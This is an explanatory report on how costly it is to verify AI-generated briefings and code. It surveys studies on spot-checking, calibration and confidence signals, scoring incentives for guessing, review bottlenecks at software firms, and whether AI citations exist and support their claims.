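Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them. For each combination of settings, they assembled 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed sets of claims and ran 20 random checks on each set. With five checks and two bad claims, flawed sets passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% when they had 80. The results matched the formula, which was almost certain to happen because a program picked the claims at random and looked up their labels.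 The test confirms the arithmetic but involved no generated reports or human reviewers. Claims with too little evidence also counted as bad, even if they were true.

### When the assumptions fail

This calculation assumes that the reviewer picks claims at random. A manager who knows that the AI model is weakest on market estimates can catch errors more reliably. If both false claims are among the ten estimates, and the manager spends all five checks there, the chance of missing both falls from 76% to 22%. The AI model's stated confidence might also help the manager choose what to check. A manager who checks whatever is quickest to look up may catch fewer errors than one who picks at random, because the AI model probably makes fewer errors on those facts.

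It also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the manager recognises only 80% of the false claims they check, and never rejects a true one. Then checking 27 claims gives 83% confidence instead of 91%, and even if the manager checks all 40, 4% of flawed briefings still pass.

Finally, the model gives all claims equal weight, which makes the manager's position look worse than it is. An error in the market size is more likely to ruin a decision than an error in a competitor's founding date. If the decision to enter the market depends on six of the 40 claims, the manager can check only those six. But a colleague may later reuse the briefing for another purpose and assume that the manager checked everything.

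### Is checking always dearer than generating?

The model generated the briefing in about a minute, while tracing its claims might take a person most of a day. Checking can also cost more money than generating, though it may not always. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 5,880 pieces of misinformation in the style of news articles, then had an AI agent with web search check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

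Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, while generating one cost between 0.13 and 4.34 cents. Most of the wide variation in the ratios therefore comes from the models' prices rather than from how hard the articles were to check.

The averages don't transfer easily to office work either. The articles were false or misleading by design, and many attached invented experts to real institutions, so an honest briefing should be easier to trace. But the agent could search only public web pages, and settling some of the claims would have required an expert or unpublished data. Huang and colleagues also estimated the effort of checking from the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts.

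Eighteen cents pays for only 16 seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour, so an organisation could easily afford to have an AI agent check every claim in every document. It is harder to know how many false claims the agent would miss. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, whose economic model of AI Murray describes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". Two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. For example, if the model took a competitor's turnover from an outdated web page, a checking agent may find the same page and confirm the figure.

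For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than generating one. Suppose a customer pays €48,210 without saying which of 30 open invoices the payment covers. A program may have to try a great many of the more than a billion possible combinations, but a clerk can confirm with one addition that the proposed invoices come to €48,210. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, calls such tests consistency checks and notes that they are necessary but not sufficient. In this example, another set of invoices might add up to the same amount.

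Software tests also take little effort to run, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. Machine-checked proofs are stronger, provided the formal statement matches what was meant to be proved.

Organisations seem to respond to these differences. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, finance departments surveyed by the software company Sage said they introduced AI first where they could review its outputs quickly and trace them clearly.

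Prose takes a lot of work to check, partly because of its form. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026), a reviewer of a scientific paper must find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions and then judge whether the evidence supports the claims. The author may have had all these connections in mind but left most of them out of the text, so every reader has to rebuild them. If a model wrote the text, those connections may never have existed.

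Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, listing its claims, evidence and assumptions and recording which supports which. The prototype is only a proof of concept, but the briefing can illustrate when a blueprint would save time. Suppose the analyst spends two extra hours attaching a source page and any calculation to each of the 40 claims, and this saves each reader half an hour. The company gains an hour overall if there are six readers, but loses an hour and a half if there is only one, unless the extra work also turns up errors.

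### Review at software companies

Software companies offer the best evidence of what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it, because their systems record who reviewed what. A developer proposes changes to a program in a pull request, which colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average for an active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so the total more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half,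 so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one comment from a reviewer, fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the lower share of pull requests reviewed does not show that reviewers had become lazy. As the total tripled, the number of pull requests with a substantive human review rose by roughly two-thirds and the number without one quadrupled, so most of the extra code was not carefully reviewed.

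The consequences for quality are unclear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers replaced it well. Or there may be defects that nobody has found, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

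Human review had become slower too. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. This may be partly because the labelled work was more complicated.

This company was a favourable place to try AI, with no limits on spending. The cost of generating code was not negligible either. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

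*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that companies elsewhere face similar limits. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (small saved changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program).

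Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Suppose a new feature takes five hours to write and five hours to review and release. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 5.5 hours instead of ten, so the same people can finish about 80% more features. Even if writing took no time, they could only double their output. The researchers estimate from their data that AI's output is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it, so more code achieves little unless people also have more time to deal with it.

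Their data fit this explanation but don't prove that review is the weak link. Developers may be putting more work into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Some of the extra code may also have little value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet.

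### Checking passed to colleagues

A software company can see the code awaiting review in its queue of pull requests. With reports and slides, the job of checking can move from the writer to the reader without anyone recording it. An analyst who forwards an AI-generated briefing without reading it saves a day of work, but the manager may then have to spend a day checking it.

The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* defines workslop as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance and leaves colleagues to do the real thinking. Forty per cent of respondents said they had received some in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time, and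 that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Accounting Today reports that 40% of it passed between colleagues of the same rank, 18% went from employees up to their managers, and 16% came down from managers or people above them.

Each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp calculates from this a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. But BetterUp's researcher told AB magazine that dealing with the same work would have taken only about 20 minutes less if the sender hadn't used AI. If only those 20 minutes count, AI's share of the $9 million is about $1.5 million. The figures also depend on people remembering accurately how long they spent and guessing correctly that a colleague had used AI.

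Other surveys measure how much of the time saved by AI is lost to checking and correcting, and their results differ widely. Accounting Today cites research by the software company Workday that puts the loss at 37%. A study by Foxit, which sells document software, found that executives believed they saved 4.6 hours a week but spent four hours and 20 minutes checking, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other employees saved 3.6 hours and spent three hours and 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes. The two companies measured different things. Workday counted time spent correcting and rewriting poor outputs, while Foxit counted all reviewing time, including time spent on outputs that turned out to be fine.

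## Stated confidence as a guide for reviewers

When employees check AI outputs, they spend much of their time on claims that turn out to be right. A manager could skip most of those claims if the model attached a reliable confidence figure to each one. For the 40-claim briefing, the manager would start with the claims that had the lowest confidence. If the two false claims were at the bottom, two checks would find both, whereas five random checks would miss both 76% of the time.

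### Calibration and detectability

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, explain it with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Detectability is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can have good calibration with poor detectability, or the reverse.

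Suppose the model gives 20 of the briefing's claims a confidence of 99% and the other 20 a confidence of 91%, and each group contains one false claim. The model is calibrated on average, because its average confidence is 95% and 38 of the 40 claims are right. But both groups are 95% right, so a manager who checks only the 91% group finds one of the two errors, no more than would be expected from checking 20 claims at random. A model that gave every claim 95% would be calibrated even by Dawid's stricter standard, which requires confidence to match accuracy at each level, but the manager could not use its confidence to choose which claims to check.

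Now suppose the model gives 60% to every true claim and 50% to both false ones. It is badly calibrated, because its stated confidence is far below its accuracy. But the manager can sort the claims by confidence and find both errors immediately.

Researchers usually measure detectability by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. As a reviewer works up from the least confident claim, the curve plots the share of false claims found so far against the share of true claims checked needlessly.

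If the two false claims in the briefing had the third and twelfth lowest stated confidence, the AUROC would be 0.84. The manager would still have to check 12 claims to find both, and wouldn't know that it was safe to stop there. To choose a stopping point, the manager would need results from similar work where somebody has already found the errors.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, were nearly impossible to answer from memory. They scored the models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).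 Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers. The Brier score improves with accuracy and detectability as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

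Other studies directly measure how well stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and their results vary widely. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 108 medical questions. However, GPT-5 got only about six of them wrong, so one or two more errors could have changed the figure considerably. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated. As models improve, organisations will need larger or harder tests to find out whether the models' confidence helps identify errors.

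In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to judge which answer came from a teenager, and their stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. Average confidence was 88% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

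In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and had to choose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 on the AUROC scale. A high rating therefore mainly indicates that the model will stick to its answer. The models may hold better information internally, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds well-calibrated signals inside them that their stated confidence does not follow.

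### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the wording doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. In the version that needs only the text of the answers, the semantic entropy is

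H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers that fall in group i.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy H is 0. If six give sales growth as 8%, three as 12% and one as 9%, H is 0.90. Ten different figures would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A reviewer would start with the claims that have the highest entropy.

Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models were from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The grouping sometimes went wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

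Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then had GPT-4 generate new answers to those questions. A company could do the same with the briefing. Generating ten new answers for each of 40 claims would take 400 short requests and probably cost less than a few minutes of the manager's time.

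Agreement between samples can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the training text contained an outdated turnover figure for a competitor, and the model gives that figure with a probability of 0.97. Ten samples will all give the wrong figure about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a University of Oxford (2024) press release, and added that the most dangerous failures come when a system is confident and systematic.

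### Token probabilities

A language model already computes a probability for every token, so the operator can use those figures if the supplier releases them. In the earlier example, the model gave "12" a probability of only 0.3 as the growth figure, which would be a good reason to check it. Kumaran compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models that answered without a chain of thought. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities, but between 0.51 and 0.68 for confidence stated as a number.

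This advantage disappeared in models that reason before answering, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. This is probably because much of the uncertainty lies in the chain of thought. Once the reasoning has reached 12%, the token "12" in the final answer is almost certain, even if the reasoning could easily have reached a different figure. Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

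Some recent products, called decision models, choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Those probabilities are much more useful for some tasks than for others. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-6 Luna. The AUROC was 0.67 when Liu, Xue and colleagues used the model to check other models' answers in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), and 0.61 when it sorted political texts into categories in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). Part of the difference may come from how each study obtained the probabilities. In the political study, GPT-6 Luna's interface left out unlikely alternatives, so many of the probabilities were exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

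On the medical questions, JEV, another decision model, gave 877 of its 1,273 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and only 15 of those (1.7%) were wrong. A reviewer who skipped those 877 answers would have avoided 69% of the checking. But with a model called Solar Decide, 10.8% of the answers that met the same cut-off were wrong, so reviewers can't assume that a threshold that works for one product will work for another.

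Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model that stated its own probabilities. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more, and these included 69% of its errors. A reviewer who rechecked only the other 12% of verdicts would miss most of the errors. They would find at most 31%, compared with an average of 12% if they rechecked the same number of verdicts at random.

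Even a moderate signal can help decide what gets a second opinion. Liu and colleagues had their most accurate decision model pass its least confident verdicts to a second model and, if necessary, a third. This raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for factual errors and for claims that conflicted with a supplied source. The method barely helped with contradictions or failures to follow instructions, where the other models did no better on the doubtful cases.

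### Why models guess

A model could also help reviewers by writing "I don't know" where it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train and test models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer containing hallucinations. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce one that guesses when it has no good answer. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing useful.

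They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

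The test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) works on a similar principle. It deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for declining, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives results for current models answering from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. When it didn't get the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time.

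The same rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score, 54. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 would come first on a test that counts only right answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon comes first when each error loses a point. If each error lost nine points, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score above zero and Claude would fall to about −130, unless it guessed less when told about the penalty. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, so developers can evidently build models that rarely guess when they don't know the answer.

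A manager may prefer the model that declines to answer more often. If the model leaves 15 of the 40 claims in a briefing blank, the analyst has more research to do but knows which claims need it.

### Six tasks in financial services

Whether confidence figures save work in practice depends on how many errors get past a reviewer who relies on them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this on six tasks from regulated finance:

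- copying 12 fields from a fund document
- screening names against a list of 36 entries
- reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions
- classifying clients under European investment rules
- summarising a fund's filing and giving a source for each material claim
- comparing fees and withdrawal terms across four filings.

Four models from different families did each task in three configurations. In the plain version, the model only did the task. In the cited version, it also had to quote a source passage and state a confidence for each item, and decline if the document didn't support an answer. The self-checked version added a step in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 resulting set-ups three times and scored 5,093 items in total.

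A set-up passed the demonstration test if it got everything right in one run on one case, which is roughly what a committee sees when it approves a pilot. The production test required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, identical output from identical input, and the presence of at least 95% of quoted passages in the source. Where the model stated a confidence, the test also required an AUROC of at least 0.70. Fifty-seven set-ups passed the demonstration test, but only 32 passed the production test.

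Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration test, 22 weren't accurate enough, 15 had uninformative confidence and eight gave different outputs on different runs. Many failed on several counts, though three failed on reproducibility alone. One open model got only 32% of the reconciliation items right. It identified whether a balance reconciled about as well as chance, and gave the right discrepancy far less often than that. A demonstration that included only the yes-or-no question could easily have missed this.

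Reproducible output can still be wrong. In name screening, all three runs agreed exactly but accuracy was 98.3%, so every error must have appeared in all three, and comparing them would have caught none. Ahuja set the model to pick the most probable token, so runs at a more random setting might have differed. Even at this setting, the fee comparison runs agreed on only 53% of items.

Ahuja then calculated the review burden, the share of the output that a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below a set limit, here 1% of items. The reviewer starts with the least confident items and stops at a threshold. Ahuja chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a company would use a pilot.

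| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | none stated | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Review burden | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Set-ups within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average response time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

Halving the review is a large saving, but the self-checked version broke the error limit in four of 20 set-ups. The cited version broke it in three, although Ahuja writes in the abstract that only the self-checked version did. The 44% figure also looks too good. Even with hindsight, keeping errors within the limit would have meant reviewing 47% of the self-checked output on average, so the reviewer probably saved the extra work by letting too many errors through. Self-checking more than doubled the response time compared with the plain version and brought no detectable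 gain in accuracy, though it made quoted passages slightly more likely to appear in the source.

The 100% figure for plain tools follows from the method, because a reviewer with no confidence figures has nothing to sort by and so checks everything. But all four models copied the fund fields perfectly in the plain version. A company that keeps accuracy records for each task could reasonably check only a small sample of those fields while still reviewing every reconciliation, and might get much of the saving without any confidence figures. The differences between tasks may also explain how such a weak signal, with average AUROCs below Ahuja's own 0.70 threshold, could halve the review burden.

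For summaries of real filings, the AUROC was 0.52, so the confidence figures were barely better than chance at separating good summaries from bad ones. Ahuja scored these summaries by whether the quoted passages appeared in the filing, not by whether an expert judged the claims true. The result is still discouraging for the manager, because summarising a filing is more like writing a briefing than copying fields is.

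Ahuja is an independent researcher, and the production thresholds reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which a program generated from known values so that the right answers would be certain. These documents were cleaner than real paperwork, on which performance would probably be worse.

Even so, one of the answer keys wrongly classified a client as meeting the size tests for professional investors, though the client's figures fell below every threshold. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because its answer matched the mistake. Ahuja's automatic checks all passed, and the error was found only because one result looked implausible. A company that sets its confidence threshold from a pilot runs the same risk, since a wrong key could make confident errors look like correct answers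 and lead reviewers to skip them.

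## Source citations

Confidence figures can help a manager decide which claims to check first, but the manager still needs a source to check them against, which a good citation provides. Many AI products now attach links to much of what they write, and a page full of links looks well researched even if the links are not useful.

### Four questions about one claim

Suppose the briefing contains the sentence "Sales in this market grew by 12% last year, the fastest growth in a decade", followed by a link to a trade association's annual report. A manager who wants to know what that citation is worth can ask four things:

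- Does the source exist?
- Is it about the same subject as the claim?
- Does it support the claim?
- Does every claim that needs a source have one?

The link may be dead, either because the association never had a page at that address or because it has taken the page down. A working link may lead to a report on a neighbouring country. The right report may give 12% as the growth in online sales and 8% for the market as a whole. Or it may give 12% for the whole market but no figures for earlier years, so that it supports the first half of the sentence but not "the fastest growth in a decade". The next sentence of the briefing may predict that growth will continue, without a citation.

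A program can test whether a link works, and a glance usually shows what a page is about, but checking whether the page supports a claim requires reading it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades the answers of AI search agents in levels. An answer passes the lowest level if its main claims cite retrieved documents that exist and are on the subject, even if the claims go well beyond what the documents contain. Overstatement counts against an answer only at later levels.

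Even a claim that passes all four tests can be out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Copilot cited a real BBC page about bird flu, but it was from 2006.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, calls a correct answer misgrounded if the source it cites doesn't support it. In the paper's example, someone correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The paper counts this as a hallucination because the answer falsely presents the case as support, but counts the same statement with no citation as only incomplete.

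### Corroborating and contributing sources

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates two relations that the word "attribution" often covers. A corroborating source supports a claim, however the claim came about, while a contributing source is training data that led the model to write it. Readers may assume that a link shows where the model got a claim, even when the source only corroborates it.

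Suppose the model picked up the 12% from a forum post in its training text, and a search then found the association's report, which gives the same figure. The report corroborates a claim that came from the post. The manager can approve the claim based on the report without knowing about the post. If the figure turned out to be wrong, though, the post would explain the error and might help the manager find others. A page that the model retrieved before answering can be both the source of a claim and support for it, but a link to the page doesn't prove that it was the source, since the model might have written the same figure without it.

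Some tools look directly for training text that contributed to an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training text, which for one of these models runs to 3.2 billion documents. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers built an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The program can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

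The tool finds the longest matches and keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, about 23 for an answer of average length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the prompt and the answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool highlighted those words and listed documents that contained them. Most such documents include the address of the original web page, so a user can judge how reliable it is. In another case, the model solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its calculation was already in the training data.

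A match proves only that the same words appear in the training text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same phrase without seeing that document, and text can match whether or not it is true.

Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens. On longer snippets, the new names broke the match into short pieces that occurred in many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrased prose would probably cause the same problem.

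For most organisations the main obstacle is that the tool needs the complete training data, which the leading commercial developers don't publish. A company using an OLMo model could get some help from the tool. If the words "grew by 12% last year" matched only an article from 2019, the manager would have good reason to suspect that the figure was out of date, but would still need a current source to find the correct figure.

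### Invented and expired links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often cited web addresses exist. They collected the links that ten AI products gave in answer to 100 research questions. Two of the products were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

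A program requested each address and counted it as dead if it gave no reply or returned any error other than "access refused", which websites often send to automated visitors even when the page is fine. The researchers then looked up every dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of saved copies of web pages. They classified the link as expired if the archive had a copy from any date, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

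Between 5% and 18% of the links supplied by the AI products were dead, depending on the product, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode did worst, with 13.3% invented. OpenAI's deep research mode had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its dead links had once worked. For four other OpenAI products, none of the dead links had an archived copy. This suggests that the models generated those addresses instead of copying them from search results, although each product supplied only 300 to 400 links.

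A real page that the archive never saved will look invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but this error inflates them. Distinguishing expired links from invented ones still helps a reviewer, who can read the archived copy of an expired page. An invented address leaves the reviewer with nothing to read and casts doubt on the claim as well.

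These ten products date from 2024 and 2025. A larger collection contains 168,021 links from three somewhat newer models. Of each model's links, 4.2% were dead for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Business had the lowest rate of the 32 fields, at 5.4%, but a briefing with 40 links would still have about two dead ones at that rate.

Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that checks links, and let the same three models use it to test and replace their links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

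The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, slow sites and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about another 2% of GPT-5.1's links may not work, still far below 16%. The model also has to act on the program's results, and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

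### Whether the source supports the claim

In the first half of 2026, working links in AI-generated reports often led to pages that were on the right subject but did not support the facts they were cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports in answer to questions from a set of 130. A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives results for six of the models.

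| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the subject | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Support ranged from 39% to 77% across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three open models in the test, including OSS-120B, often failed to produce a report with any citations.

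When models searched more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% when the model could make only two tool calls (searches and similar actions), 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The cited pages stayed on topic, and Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts as the amount of material grew.

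The scoring probably undercounts support. The judging model gave no credit in uncertain cases, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. For the relevance test, they cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention doing this for the support test, but if they did, a growth rate on page 30 of an annual report would have counted as missing.

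The results also depend on how the study paired claims with citations. It counted a citation at the end of a passage for every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation belonged only to the last one. Each source also had to support the whole sentence by itself. If one source gives the 12% and another shows that no year in the past decade was better, the sentence is well supported, but neither source passes.

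Both rules are likely to lower the percentages more in long reports that combine many sources, so they may explain part of the fall with extra searching. The starting percentages, measured at two tool calls, are also uncertain because they could be based on as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. It seems safe to conclude that citations were relevant much more often than they supported the claims, but not that 83% of GPT-5.4's claims lacked support after a long search.

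The amount of text a model is given from each source may matter more than the number of sources it finds. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of this with a small model that runs on a laptop. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. It cited only about 40% of the papers that human authors had cited on the same topic, regardless of how much text it was given. The briefing could also miss relevant sources. A press release might fully support the 12% figure while a better source, such as the national statistics office, gives a different figure and goes uncited.

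### Tests with human reviewers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU with the BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and read the answers themselves. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

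The sourcing figure covers missing citations as well as ones that don't support the claim, so it isn't comparable with the support rates above. In an answer about Chinese exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures, many of which were in neither of the two sources it cited. Perplexity's answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine sources and used three. The unused sources included an article on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

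The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' content where possible, which most users don't do. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, and all four products have changed since.

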